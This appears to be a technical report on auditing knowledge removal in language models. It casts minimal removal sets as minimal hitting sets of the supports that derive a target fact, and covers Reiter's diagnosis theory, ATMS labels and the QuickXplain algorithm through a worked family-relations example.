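# Minimal hitting sets and consistency-based diagnosis for auditing knowledge removal in language models

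## Why a removed fact may still be deducible

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that designated information no longer influences it, while keeping its other abilities as they were. Originally, a person would withdraw a training record, and the developer had to produce the model that training without that record would have given. With large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, people often ask instead for the removal of a fact, such as that one named person is another's child. Nobody can list the documents from which the model learned that fact. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a request needs an explicit target and its own standard of success, because there is no withdrawn record to compare against.

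*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety as the usual motives for removing knowledge from a model. The privacy motive is backed by Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain cases. The European Data Protection Board counts this among the most frequently exercised GDPR rights. Copyright is also a motive, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. The safety motive concerns knowledge such as how to synthesise a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may rebuild such knowledge by recombining harmless knowledge that it keeps. A model can rebuild a single removed fact about a family in the same way.

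The surest way to remove a document from a model is to train a new model without it. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Models in the dark* that this is expensive enough for France's data-protection authority to accept the cost as a possible ground for refusing a request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining keeps the deleted documents from affecting the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but guarantees nothing about what the new model can produce from the remaining documents. In one of their examples, a developer retrains a model without a certain person's records. When a user types in some public details about that person, the model produces sensitive information about the person's health because it has learned from the records of similar people. In a simpler example, a developer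 deletes every sentence stating that Wyatt is Camila's child and retrains, but the new model can still learn from other sentences who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is.

Most practitioners adjust the existing model instead of retraining it, typically with a short run of further training that makes the unwanted answers less likely. Someone then has to check whether the adjustment worked. Training data are a poor guide for this check because, as Graßhoff and colleagues explain, a model may fail to retain things that were in its data and may infer things that never were. The organisation that receives the request may also not hold the data. Regulators look at the finished model for similar reasons. In an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous, the EDPB (2024) tells national authorities to consider what someone could obtain from the model "directly or indirectly" by reasonably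 likely means. The opinion does not discuss deduction from family relations, though "indirectly" could arguably include it.

An auditor questions the model and checks its answers. Xu and colleagues stress that a pass supports a claim of removal only for the routes, conditions and times that the auditor tested. Most existing tests work one sentence at a time, according to *GONE* (2026), although facts in language models are connected to each other. Such tests don't check whether the model can deduce the removed fact from related ones.

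### Facts, rules and closure

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem precisely and provides a synthetic benchmark of family relations. It defines a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so (Wyatt, father, Xavier) means "Wyatt's father is Xavier". A rule has the form B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → A, where each part is a triple with variables in place of names. If replacing the variables with names makes every triple on the left one of the available facts, the rule yields the triple on the right.

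Let K be the set of facts that a model holds and R a set of rules. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules add nothing new. We compute it by applying the rules to K, adding the results, and repeating until a round adds nothing. This process always stops if there are finitely many names and relations.

Now let t be the target, the fact that someone wants the model to lose, and let U be the set of facts that an unlearning method in fact removes. Superficial unlearning removes the target and goes no further. Deep unlearning also makes the target underivable from what the model keeps:

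t ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R).

A set U with this property is a removal set. Supports help explain why a given U has or lacks the property. A support is a minimal set of facts from which the rules yield the target t, meaning that no smaller set inside it also yields t. The set {t} is itself a support, because the closure of a set contains the set. Some authors treat the target separately and use "supporting" only for the indirect routes. Counting {t} as a support lets one definition cover both the direct route and the indirect ones.

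### The running example

Seven facts about one family are enough to show the difficulty.

| Name | Triple | In words |
|---|---|---|
| t | (Camila, child, Wyatt) | Camila's child is Wyatt (the target) |
| h | (Camila, husband, Xavier) | Camila's husband is Xavier |
| f1 | (Wyatt, father, Xavier) | Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| s | (Wyatt, sister, Ana) | Wyatt's sister is Ana |
| f2 | (Ana, father, Xavier) | Ana's father is Xavier |
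| b | (Wyatt, brother, Ben) | Wyatt's brother is Ben |
| f3 | (Ben, father, Xavier) | Ben's father is Xavier |

The rules are these:

1. (X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y). A husband's child is the wife's child.
2. (Y, sister, W) ∧ (W, father, Z) → (Y, father, Z). A sister's father is one's own father.
3. (Y, brother, W) ∧ (W, father, Z) → (Y, father, Z). A brother's father is one's own father.

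Camila, Wyatt, Xavier and the first rule come from Wu and colleagues. Ana and Ben are added here to give two more ways to deduce the target. The rules hold without exception in the example, but not in real families. A stepchild breaks the first rule, and a half-sibling can break the other two. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) object to fixed rules for this reason in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, since much real inference is a matter of degree.

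We derive the supports here by working backwards from t. Either t is among the facts, which gives the support {t}, or it must follow from a rule. Only rule 1 has "child" on its right-hand side. With Camila for X and Wyatt for Y, it requires a Z who is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Xavier is the only husband on the list, so the second support is {h, f1}, the facts that he is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

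No rule derives a "husband" triple, so h has no substitute, but the rules can derive f1 in two ways. Rule 2, with Wyatt for Y, Ana for W and Xavier for Z, derives f1 from s and f2, which gives {h, s, f2}. Rule 3 derives f1 from b and f3, which gives {h, b, f3}. The search ends there because the list names no sister or brother of Ana or Ben through whom the rules could derive f2 or f3.

The four sets are also minimal. Take {h, s, f2}: without h the rules yield f1 and stop, without s they yield only that Ana is Camila's child, and without f2 they yield nothing. The set with Ben behaves the same way, and neither h nor f1 gives t alone. The supports are therefore

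{t}, {h, f1}, {h, s, f2} and {h, b, f3}.

Applying the rules to the seven listed facts yields two more, (Camila, child, Ana) and (Camila, child, Ben), so the full closure contains nine facts. Three deletions can be compared with this closure.

If only t is deleted, six facts remain, and t can be deduced from h and f1 in one step. The closure of these six facts is therefore the same nine facts as before.

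Deleting t and h leaves five facts. Rule 1 no longer applies, because it needs a fact about a husband. Rules 2 and 3 yield only f1, which is already among the five, so the closure is just those five facts. It does not contain the target, so {t, h} is a removal set. However, the model also loses Camila's marriage, and an outsider can no longer deduce that Ana and Ben are her children, although nobody asked for either change.

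Deleting t, f1 and s (the target, the fact about Wyatt's father and the link to Wyatt's sister) looks more thorough than the last attempt, but t can still be deduced. Rule 3 derives f1 from b and f3, which were not deleted, and rule 1 then derives t from h and f1. Deleting either b or f3 as well would have blocked this derivation. Since a different set of only two deletions succeeds, the number of facts removed is a poor sign of whether the target is out of reach. Wu and colleagues would call this attempt superficial too, since they apply the word to any unlearning that removes the target but leaves it derivable.

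### Two senses in which a model still knows a fact

Suppose a developer has made a model stop answering the direct question about Camila and Wyatt but has left h and f1 untouched. Saying that the model "still knows" the fact can mean that the model itself combines h and f1 when a question requires it. It can also mean that a person can ask the model who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, get "Xavier" both times, and draw the conclusion themselves.

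Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested something close to the first sense. They removed facts from three models with six methods, then asked questions that depend on a removed fact without mentioning it. For example, after removing a man's country of citizenship, they asked on which continent he held citizenship. They measured the percentage fall in accuracy relative to the original model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one method lowered accuracy by 59 per cent on direct questions and 63.5 per cent on questions that chain two facts, but only 27.6 per cent on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. But another method on the same model lowered accuracy more on the backward questions (88.6 per cent) than on the direct ones (72 per cent).

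These results show that a model's failure to answer the direct question is weak evidence that the fact was removed. They are less informative about whether the model deduces the fact from others. A model that names the right continent may have deduced the country from other facts, retained the country but stopped naming it, or guessed, which is easier with continents than with countries.

Wu and colleagues mean the second sense, since their adversary extracts the two remaining facts and deduces the target from them. Wei and colleagues likewise define unlearning against a strong adversary who questions the model and reasons over the answers. Such an adversary can conclude that Mount Fuji is a volcano by learning that it has a crater and how craters form.

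The two senses can lead to different conclusions. A weak model may hold h and f1 but never combine them, so it has lost the target in the first sense but not in the second. Conversely, a model may reveal the target in response to an indirect question even though the auditor's probes (the questions or measurements used to decide whether it holds a fact) have found no support. The second sense is the better basis for an exact method because it requires only a list of facts and a set of rules, and once these are fixed the answer does not depend on how well the model reasons. It is also the more cautious choice where h and f1 are easy to extract, because anyone can give them to a better reasoner later.

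How much supporting knowledge survives in recent models depends heavily on the model and the training method. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, trained Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B to lose only 100 well-connected facts about Harry Potter characters. They then scored the damage to the chains of other facts that lead to each target. A score of 0 means that the model's confidence in the weakest fact of a chain is unchanged on average, and a score of 1 means that every chain is broken. Across five unlearning methods, the scores ran from 0.56 to 0.84 on Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.57 on Gemma. Training against the target alone thus damaged much of the supporting knowledge, apparently as a side effect, but left many chains intact. When the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in Qwen, a common way to save computation, the scores fell to between −0.64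 and 0.11. A negative score means that increased confidence in the surviving chains outweighed the effect of the broken ones. All these scores measure whether the facts needed for a deduction remain, not how often the model deduces the target.

An auditor who adopts the second sense has to find the supports and then a removal set that removes as little other knowledge as possible. Seven facts have 128 subsets, few enough to check by hand. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues has 400 family relations, which have more than 10¹²⁰ subsets. A target can also have many supports. In a search over 200 targets, Wang and colleagues accepted about 20 supporting chains per target in Qwen and about 16 in Gemma.

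Engineers faced a search with the same structure in the 1980s, when they developed consistency-based diagnosis to work out which components of a device could be faulty, given that its behaviour contradicts its design. Can those methods make removal audits computationally practical, and do they find better removal sets than random pruning? Random pruning, the procedure of Wu and colleagues, starts from a large removal set and puts facts back in random order as long as the target stays underivable. Which of the diagnosis methods' guarantees still hold when the auditor has to identify the model's facts using probes that are sometimes wrong?

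## Consistency-based diagnosis, and the removal audit as a case of it

Consistency-based diagnosis took its standard form in two papers in *Artificial Intelligence*. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives the definitions and proofs, and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a working program and its tests on digital circuits. Other diagnostic programs of the period relied on rules of thumb, such as which part usually fails when a certain symptom appears. Consistency-based diagnosis needs only the design of the device, a list of its components and measurements that contradict what the design predicts.

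### A faulty circuit

Both papers discuss a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives a 3 and a 2, so each should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. An engineer measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

Reiter represents such a device by a finite set of components and a set of logical sentences, the system description SD. The measurements form another set of sentences, OBS. AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. SD includes the rule that a multiplier that is not abnormal outputs the product of its inputs, but it doesn't specify the output of an abnormal multiplier. Assuming that every component is healthy means adding ¬AB(c), "c is not abnormal", for every c. In this circuit, that assumption implies an output of 12 at A1, which contradicts the measurements.

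A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given the observations. Formally, {c₁, …, cₖ} is a conflict if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)}

is inconsistent. The set {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict, since these three components would together produce 12 where the engineer measured 10. There is a less obvious conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, although the output of A2 looks right. If M1 and A1 are healthy, the reading of 10 means that M2 output 4. A healthy M3 and a healthy A2 would then give 4 + 6 = 10 at the second output, where the engineer measured 12. Both conflicts are minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them is a conflict.

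A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components such that all the components outside Δ can be healthy:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ} is consistent.

Reiter's original definition also asserts that the members of Δ are abnormal, but he proves that this makes no difference. The circuit has four diagnoses: {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. Under the last, M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, which explains both readings. M2 alone is not a diagnosis because a faulty M2 could explain the reading of 10 but not the reading of 12.

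### Reiter's theorem

Reiter proved that a set of components is a diagnosis exactly when it is a minimal hitting set of the minimal conflicts. De Kleer and Williams independently reached the same characterisation, but without a formal proof. In the circuit, A1 and M1 each belong to both minimal conflicts, so each is a diagnosis on its own. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it must be combined with a component from the other conflict. Adding A1 or M1 would not give a minimal set, so the remaining diagnoses are {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}.

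The following proof shortens Reiter's. Let D be any set of components. We first show that the components outside D can all be healthy exactly when D shares an element with every minimal conflict.

Suppose some minimal conflict S lies entirely outside D. Assuming that every component in S is healthy contradicts the observations, and further assumptions about other components cannot remove the contradiction. The components outside D therefore cannot all be healthy.

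Now suppose the components outside D cannot all be healthy, so that they form a conflict. Let S be a conflict with the fewest components among those made up only of components outside D, possibly all of them. No smaller conflict lies inside S, so S is a minimal conflict, and D contains none of its components.

It follows that the sets whose removal restores consistency are exactly the sets that hit every minimal conflict. The minimal sets of the two kinds must then also coincide, and these are the diagnoses and the minimal hitting sets. ∎

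The argument relies on almost nothing specific to circuits. Reiter requires only that every sentence of the logic be either true or false and that "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings. He suggests medicine and databases as other applications.

### From components to facts

A removal audit fits this scheme if facts take the place of components.

| Diagnosis | Removal audit | In the circuit | In the running example |
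|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Fact | M1 | h |
| Healthy | Retained | M1 multiplies correctly | The model still holds h |
| System description | Rules | How the parts behave and connect | Rules 1 to 3 |
| Observation | Requirement that the target be underivable | Outputs of 10 and 12 | t must not follow |
| Conflict | Set of facts that yields the target | {A1, A2, M1, M2} | {h, f1, s} |
| Minimal conflict | Support | {A1, M1, M2} | {h, f1} |
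| Diagnosis | Minimal removal set | {M2, A2} | {t, h} |

The row for the observation needs some justification, since a measurement reports what happened and a requirement states what someone wants. One way to connect them, derived here, is to treat "the target is false" as if it were an observation. For every fact k, the system description gets the sentence ¬AB(k) → k, "if k is retained, k holds", and it also contains the rules. Let S be a set of retained facts. If the rules derive t from S, then S contradicts the supposed observation and is a conflict. If they do not, imagine a world in which exactly the facts in the closure Ω(S, R) are true. Every rule holds there, everything in S is true and t is false, so there is no contradiction. Conflicts are therefore exactly the sets of facts from which the target can be derived, and Reiter's theorem gives:

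*The minimal removal sets are the minimal hitting sets of the supports.*

In the running example the supports are {t}, {h, f1}, {h, s, f2} and {h, b, f3}. Every removal set must contain t. If it also contains h, it hits the other three supports, which gives {t, h}. If it doesn't contain h, it needs f1, one of s and f2, and one of b and f3. There are thus five minimal removal sets:

{t, h}, {t, f1, s, b}, {t, f1, s, f3}, {t, f1, f2, b} and {t, f1, f2, f3}.

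We can check one of the minimal removal sets against the definition without using the theorem. Deleting {t, f1, s, b} leaves h, f2 and f3, from which the rules derive only that Ana and Ben are Camila's children. Restoring any one of the four deleted facts completes a support, so all four deletions are necessary. Of the 128 subsets of the seven facts, 87 yield the target, and each of these contains at least one of the four supports. The other 41 are what remains after a successful deletion, and every such deletion includes at least one of the five minimal removal sets.

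*DynamicHS* (Rodler, 2020) uses a more general form of diagnosis that does not need the supposed observation. A problem consists of sentences that may be faulty, background sentences that are beyond doubt, sentences that must be true, and sentences that must not follow. For example, the designers of a university's knowledge base may require that "every researcher is a professor" does not follow from it. In a removal audit, the facts are the sentences open to deletion, the rules are background, and the target is the sentence that must not follow.

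This form also lets an auditor protect facts by moving them into the background. Suppose the developer is not allowed to delete Camila's marriage, h. The supports shrink to {t}, {f1}, {s, f2} and {b, f3}, and only the four removal sets with four facts remain. If f1 is also protected, no removal set exists, because the protected facts yield the target by themselves. Reiter's corresponding result for devices is that a diagnosis exists exactly when the system description and the observations are consistent.

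The correspondence does not extend to choosing between diagnoses. In a broken circuit, particular components are faulty, and an engineer takes more measurements to find out which. De Kleer and Williams use the components' failure probabilities to choose the measurement expected to reduce the uncertainty most. In a removal audit, all five minimal removal sets make the target underivable, so there is no single correct set to discover, and a developer chooses among them by what else the model would lose.

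### When an added fact blocks a derivation

The first half of the proof assumed that a contradiction survives when more assumptions are added. For a removal audit, this means that adding facts never removes a derivation. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If A ⊆ B, then everything that follows from A also follows from B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* includes monotonicity among the three conditions that define a consequence operation. The closure in the running example is monotonic because its rules only require that certain facts be present, so any step that can be taken from A can also be taken from B.

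Rules with exceptions can break this property. Suppose that Camila adopted Wyatt and that the model also holds a fact m, "Wyatt's birth mother is Dana". Someone might replace rule 1 with the more careful rule that a husband's child is the wife's child unless the list names another woman as the birth mother. This rule derives the target from h and f1 alone, but not from h, f1 and m together. A developer who deletes m as a precaution therefore makes the target derivable.

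Part of the theorem holds even without monotonicity, which the second half of the proof did not use. Deleting at least one fact from every support still makes the target underivable, but it may no longer be necessary. If h, f1 and m are all retained, the target is underivable even though the support {h, f1} is intact. Deleting a minimal hitting set may then remove facts needlessly. Monotonicity can also fail when a language model is the consistency judge, since adding an irrelevant statement may change its verdict.

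Whether the assumption is acceptable depends on the adversary. Fixed rules without exceptions describe someone who draws every conclusion the rules permit and never takes one back. A careful human reader would sometimes withdraw a conclusion after learning more. For an audit, it seems safer to assume the less careful reader, who in this case will correctly conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child.

### The same structure in belief revision and databases

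Researchers in belief revision study contraction, the operation of giving up a belief that one's other beliefs imply. Hansson's *Kernel contraction* develops a form of it that closely matches a removal audit, and Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* compares Hansson's definitions with Reiter's. A kernel is a minimal subset of the beliefs that implies the unwanted one, so it corresponds to a support. An incision function selects at least one belief from every kernel, and contraction removes the selected beliefs. The selection is a hitting set, though it need not be minimal. In the running example, {t, h, s} is a permitted incision even though s does not need to be deleted.

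In Hansson's framework the rules can be among the beliefs, and a kernel would then be {h, f1, rule 1}. Deleting the rule would formally succeed but do little for a removal audit, because almost everyone knows that a husband's child is usually the wife's child and can apply the rule to what the model reveals. The same problem arises in Wassermann's work on circuits, since nobody wants to "repair" a device by giving up the description of how it should work. Wassermann uses an incision function that selects assumptions about healthy components for removal whenever possible. An auditor gets the same effect by treating the rules as background.

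A debate in belief revision bears on what should happen if a model relearns the target. A well-known postulate, Recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything that was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. If a reliable source later reports that she did have a child, the beliefs in a son and a daughter should not automatically return. Deletion from a list of facts also violates Recovery, because adding t back after deleting {t, h} does not restore h. This is an advantage for privacy, since one leaked fact should not bring back the others.

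Deletion propagation is a closely related problem in database research. A query computes a table from stored tables, and the task is to delete stored rows so that a particular row disappears from the result. The stored rows correspond to facts, and each minimal combination of stored rows that produces the unwanted row corresponds to a support. The damage can be measured by the number of stored rows deleted or by the number of other rows that disappear from the result.

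The two counts can also disagree in the running example. The set {t, h} deletes two facts and {t, f1, s, b} deletes four, but the closure shrinks from nine facts to five in both cases, because deleting h also blocks the deductions about Ana and Ben. The other three minimal removal sets leave closures of only three or four facts. A developer who cares about everything that can be deduced from the model, not only the facts on the list, has no reason to prefer the smallest removal set here.

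### Four audit questions

Once an unlearning method has removed a set U of facts, an auditor may want to know several things:

1. Is the target still derivable?
2. If so, how many further facts must go?
3. How close did the method come to some minimal removal set?
4. What are all the minimal removal sets?

Forward chaining, which applies the rules repeatedly to compute the closure, can decide whether the target is still derivable without hitting sets or even supports. An efficient version keeps a count, for each instance of a rule (the rule with names in place of its variables), of the left-hand facts that are still missing. When a fact becomes available, the procedure lowers the count of each instance that needs it. When a count reaches zero, that instance's right-hand fact becomes available too. Each fact is processed only once, so the total work is proportional to the combined length of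 the instances.

A rule with v variables has nᵛ instances when there are n names, so for a fixed set of rules the work grows only polynomially with the number of names. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues has 100 fictitious people and 48 rules. Its rules for "child" have at most three variables. If all 48 do, there are at most 48 million instances, which an ordinary computer can handle. Most of these can be ignored because their left-hand facts are false.

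Forward chaining can also check whether a proposed removal set is minimal. The auditor restores each deleted fact on its own and runs the procedure again. If the target becomes derivable every time, the set is minimal, because by monotonicity restoring several facts at once would also make the target derivable. Checking a set of k facts takes k + 1 runs, including one to confirm that it is a removal set.

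The number of further facts that must go is the size of a smallest hitting set of the supports that survive the deletion. This differs from how close the method came to a minimal removal set, which Wu and colleagues measure by recall. For each minimal removal set U*, they calculate the share of its facts that the method removed, and recall is the highest of these shares:

recall = max over U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|.

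The three deletions from the running example show the difference.

| Deleted facts | Target derivable? | Further facts needed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | Yes | 1 (h) | 1/2 |
| t, h | No | 0 | 1 |
| t, f1, s | Yes | 1 (h, b or f3) | 3/4 |

Deleting only t leaves the developer one fact short of success, and so does deleting t, f1 and s. Recall is nevertheless higher for the larger deletion, because it covers three of the four facts in a removal set.

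Recall equals 1 exactly when the target is underivable. If the target is underivable after U is deleted, then U contains a minimal removal set, so recall is 1. Conversely, if recall is 1, then U contains a whole minimal removal set, and by monotonicity deleting more facts cannot make the target derivable again. Forward chaining is therefore enough to check whether recall is 1, and hitting sets are needed only to distinguish one failure from another.

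Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four language models, removing 55 target facts one at a time. They reported the accuracy on facts outside the best-matching removal set once recall had reached at least 0.8. The best average was 0.77, for gradient ascent (training the model to make the target less likely) on Llama2-7b. A recall of 0.8 falls short of deep unlearning, because some targets in the benchmark require the removal of more than ten facts, and a method that removes nine out of ten still leaves the target derivable. If removing more facts always lowers accuracy, the accuracy at a recall of exactly 1 could only be the same or lower, so the published figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost in deep unlearning.

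Recall also depends on knowing the minimal removal sets, and there can be a great many of them. Suppose Wyatt has k siblings instead of two, each linked to Xavier in the same way as Ana and Ben. There are then k + 2 supports. A removal set without h has to break the route through each sibling separately, and there are two ways to break each route, so there are 2ᵏ minimal removal sets without h and one with it. With ten siblings, 12 supports produce 1,025 minimal removal sets. Large numbers also occur in practice. Rodler (2016), in *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics*, cites a real knowledge base with 1,300 formulas and 1,782 minimal diagnoses. Reiter's hitting-set tree can list the minimal removal sets from smallest to largest, so an auditor who wants only the smallest can stop at the first one.

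## Finding the minimal sets of facts that still give the target away

A search for hitting sets needs supports as input. So far we have found them by hand, working backwards from the target through three rules, but this would be impractical with the 48 rules and 400 facts in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. An auditor who has the rules in writing can have a program record how it derived each conclusion as it computes the closure. An auditor who can only test whether a given set of facts yields the target can have a program start from a set that does and shrink it. Rodler calls methods that look inside the reasoning program "glass-box" and methods that only call it "black-box".

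### Recording derivations

An assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) keeps such records. In *An Assumption-Based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) has a problem solver draw the inferences and a truth maintenance system record them. For each fact in the closure, an ATMS stores a label, a list of sets of starting facts that yield it. The lecture slides *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* list four properties a label should have. It is sound if every set in it yields the fact, complete if every set that yields the fact contains a set in the label, and minimal if no set in it contains another. It must also be consistent, which rules out sets that lead to a contradiction, but the rules of the running example never produce one. The label of the target is therefore exactly the list of its supports.

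To compute the labels, the program first gives each listed fact a label containing only the fact itself. Whenever a rule applies, the program picks one set from the label of each fact on the left-hand side, merges them, and adds the result to the label of the fact on the right. It does this for every possible choice and then deletes any set that contains another set in the same label. If a label has changed, the program reapplies the rules that use it. In the running example, the labels of t and f1 develop like this:

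| Rule applied | To | Label after this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | | t: {t}; f1: {f1} |
| Rule 1 | h, f1 | t: {t}, {h, f1} |
| Rule 2 | s, f2 | f1: {f1}, {s, f2} |
| Rule 3 | b, f3 | f1: {f1}, {s, f2}, {b, f3} |
| Rule 1 again | h, f1 | t: {t}, {h, f1}, {h, s, f2}, {h, b, f3} |

The last row contains the four supports. The same run also labels the two conclusions that nobody asked to remove. The only set in the label of (Camila, child, Ana) is {h, f2}, and for Ben it is {h, f3}, so a developer can see in advance that deleting h will remove both conclusions.

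Database researchers call a similar record the why-provenance of a query result. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) studies it for Datalog, a query language whose rules have the same form as rules 1 to 3. The paper defines why-provenance using proof trees, which have the conclusion at the root, stored facts at the leaves, and a rule applied at each branching. The why-provenance collects the leaf set of each possible proof tree.

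These sets need not be minimal. Suppose the list also contained w, "Ana's brother is Wyatt". A proof tree could then derive f1 from s and f2, f2 from w and a second occurrence of f1, and that second occurrence from b and f3. With h added, the leaves are {h, s, w, b, f3}. This set belongs to the why-provenance of the target, but an ATMS would delete it from the label because it contains {h, b, f3}. Calautti and colleagues find such trees unnatural and propose a stricter definition, under which every occurrence of a fact in a tree must have the same derivation.

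Calautti and colleagues prove that for some recursive rules, deciding whether a given set of facts belongs to the why-provenance is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. (Rules 2 and 3 are recursive, since they derive "father" facts from "father" facts.) The problem is just as hard under the stricter definition, but very easy without recursion. Requiring minimal sets, as an ATMS does, makes the check much easier even with recursive rules. The hard part of the database problem is finding out whether some derivation uses every fact in the set, including facts that aren't needed to derive the target, and a minimal set has no such facts. As with a removal set, checking whether k facts form a support takes k + 1 runs of forward chaining, one on all k facts and one with each fact left out.

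### How many supports there can be

A complete label lists every support, and the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of facts. An example constructed for this report shows this using only the rules of the running example. Suppose f1 is not on the list and Wyatt is linked to Xavier only by a chain of siblings. Wyatt has a listed sister and a listed brother, who both have the same listed brother, and the pattern repeats from him. After m repetitions, the last person's father is listed as Xavier. Every derivation of the target has to go through either the sister or the brother in each repetition, so there are 2ᵐ supports apart from {t}.

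Each stage takes four facts, so m stages take 4m + 2, counting h and the last "father" fact. Ten stages take 42 facts and have 1,024 supports. Ninety-nine stages take 398 facts, about as many as in the benchmark, and have more than 10²⁹ supports. No family looks like this, but chains of places or organisations could branch in the same way. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, cite Sperner's theorem for an upper limit. If no set in a collection drawn from n facts contains another, the collection has at most as many sets as there are subsets of n/2 facts (rounded down). They add that many real constraint problems have exponentially many minimal sets.

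A target with many supports can still be easy to remove. All the supports in the sibling chain except {t} contain h, so {t, h} is still a minimal removal set. The family with ten siblings of Wyatt in the previous section had the opposite imbalance, with 12 supports and 1,025 minimal removal sets. It is therefore often better to compute supports one at a time and stop when there are enough.

### Shrinking a set one fact at a time

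Suppose a developer has deleted only t, and the auditor has confirmed that the remaining six facts still yield it. The deletion method goes through these facts in some order, leaving out each one and repeating the test. If t is still derivable, the fact stays out; otherwise it goes back in.

With the order h, f1, s, f2, b, f3, the method first leaves out h, which makes the target underivable, so it puts h back. It then leaves out f1, s and f2, and the target can still be derived through Ben. Removing either b or f3 would break that route, so the method keeps both. After six tests, it has found the support {h, b, f3}. The reverse order also takes six tests but gives {h, f1}, because the method discards the facts about Ben and Ana before it reaches f1.

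The result is always a support. Each fact that went back was necessary at that point, and later steps could only shrink the set. By monotonicity, a fact that is necessary in a set is still necessary in any subset that yields the target.

Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov show in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae* that the same methods can find several other kinds of minimal sets. The methods require only a property that the full set has and that a set keeps as it grows. Yielding the target is such a property for sets of kept facts, as is making the target underivable for sets of deleted facts. The random pruning of Wu and colleagues is the deletion method applied to deleted facts in random order.

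### QuickXplain

The deletion method needs n tests for n facts, even if the support has only two or three. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can discard many facts after a single test. It splits the facts into two halves and then takes two steps:

1. Keep the whole first half as background, meaning that its facts are present in every test, and find a minimal part of the second half that completes a derivation. If the first half yields the target alone, this part is empty and the whole second half can go.
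2. Now keep only the part just found as background, and find a minimal part of the first half that completes a derivation.

The two parts together form a support. Within each step, QuickXplain splits the half that it is searching and repeats the procedure until it reaches single facts. On the six facts, in the order h, f1, s, f2, b, f3, it makes four tests:

| Facts tested | Target derivable? | Consequence |
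|---|---|---|
| h, f1, s | Yes | f2, b and f3 can go |
| h | No | f1 or s is needed |
| h, f1 | Yes | s can go, f1 stays |
| f1 | No | h stays |

The support is {h, f1}. Unlike the deletion method, QuickXplain tends to keep facts from the start of the list, so an auditor should start the list with the facts most likely to give the target away, such as those that mention Camila or Wyatt.

*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) gives a full proof that the result is minimal, and the main step is short. Let R be the part of the second half found in step 1, and L the part of the first half found in step 2. No fact in L can be removed, because step 2 made L minimal with R as background. Suppose some fact in R could be removed, so that L and the rest of R still yield the target. By monotonicity, the whole first half and the rest of R would also yield it. This contradicts step 1,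 which made R minimal with the whole first half as background.

QuickXplain isn't always faster, because splitting a set saves little when almost every fact in it is needed. After the failed deletion of t, f1 and s, the facts h, f2, b and f3 remain, and {h, b, f3} is the only support. The deletion method needs four tests, while QuickXplain needs five: {h, f2}, {h, f2, b}, {h, f2, f3}, {b, f3} and {h, b, f3}.

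### The number of tests

For a support of k facts among n, QuickXplain needs at most about

2k log₂(n/k) + 2k

tests. The bound can be derived by counting blocks, here for the case where n and k are powers of two. Every block of facts that results from a split costs at most one test. If a block contains no fact of the final support, QuickXplain discards it without splitting it further. If it does contain one, QuickXplain splits it unless it is already a single fact. The number of splits is largest when the k facts are spread evenly over the list. There are then 1 + 2 + 4 + … + k/2 = k − 1 splits before each of the k facts has its own block, followed by k splits at each of log₂(n/k) further levels. Every split produces two blocks, which gives at most 2(k − 1) + 2k log₂(n/k) tests. The initial check that the full set yields the target adds one more.

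For a support of three facts among 400, log₂(400/3) is about 7.06, so the formula gives 6 × 7.06 + 6 ≈ 48 tests. The deletion method needs 400. If the three facts come first on the list, QuickXplain finishes after 11 tests, so a good order can save more than three quarters of the 48 tests.

No other method could do much better in the worst case. Suppose the target has exactly one support, and the auditor knows that it contains k facts but not which ones. A method that makes q yes-or-no tests can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, even if it chooses each test in the light of the earlier answers. Since each sequence leads to one result, and any of the k-subsets of the n facts could be the support, there must be at least as many sequences as subsets. It follows that

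q ≥ log₂ C(n, k),

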